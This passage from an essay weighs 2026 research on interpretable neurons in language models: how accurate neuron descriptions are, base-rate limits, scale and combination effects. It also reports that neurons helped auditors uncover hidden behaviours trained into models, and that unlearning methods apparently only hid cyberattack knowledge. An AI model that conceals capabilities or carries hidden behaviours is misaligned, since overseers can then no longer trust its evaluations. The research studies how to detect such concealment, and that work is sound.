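A label for a neuron needs the same scrutiny that McDermott gave to a loop called UNDERSTAND. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tested their labels in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that made a neuron fire from random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

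These are good results for descriptions of a sentence or so, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and its description is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the description will correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995. testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether the descriptions also hold for unusual inputs, such as gibberish or prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A safety inspector would care most about these inputs. As with the photographs of tanks, two descriptions can agree on every ordinary text and differ on unusual ones.

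Size is also still a problem. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's specialised sub-networks while raising its prediction loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that an inspector could ignore most neurons at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron description, a person would need nearly 800 hours to read those for a single token in the largest model. AI agents can read much faster, but their overseers would then have to trust them.

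Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought several of Cammarata's examples still looked like mixtures, and did not think the essay changed the overall picture much. He also worried that neurons with innocent descriptions might be harmful in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and many more groups of three.

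The 2026 work seriously weakens the old claim that a trained network's behaviour is scattered across numbers that mean nothing individually. Muehlhauser's 2013 ranking put neural networks near the bottom partly for that reason. The work also helps with the problem that Byrnes, LeCun and Soares left open, since designers have a better chance of finding the learned concept they want to connect a goal to. It doesn't yet provide the theory Yudkowsky wanted, which would let designers know what a system is aiming for in untested situations. They could understand each part of a network and still miss what the parts do in combination.

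Readable neurons are already useful for some safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. A further test involved "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. The neurons helped to show that most of the unlearning methods had apparently hidden the knowledge and left it in the model, even though the treated models scored lower on questions about the subject.
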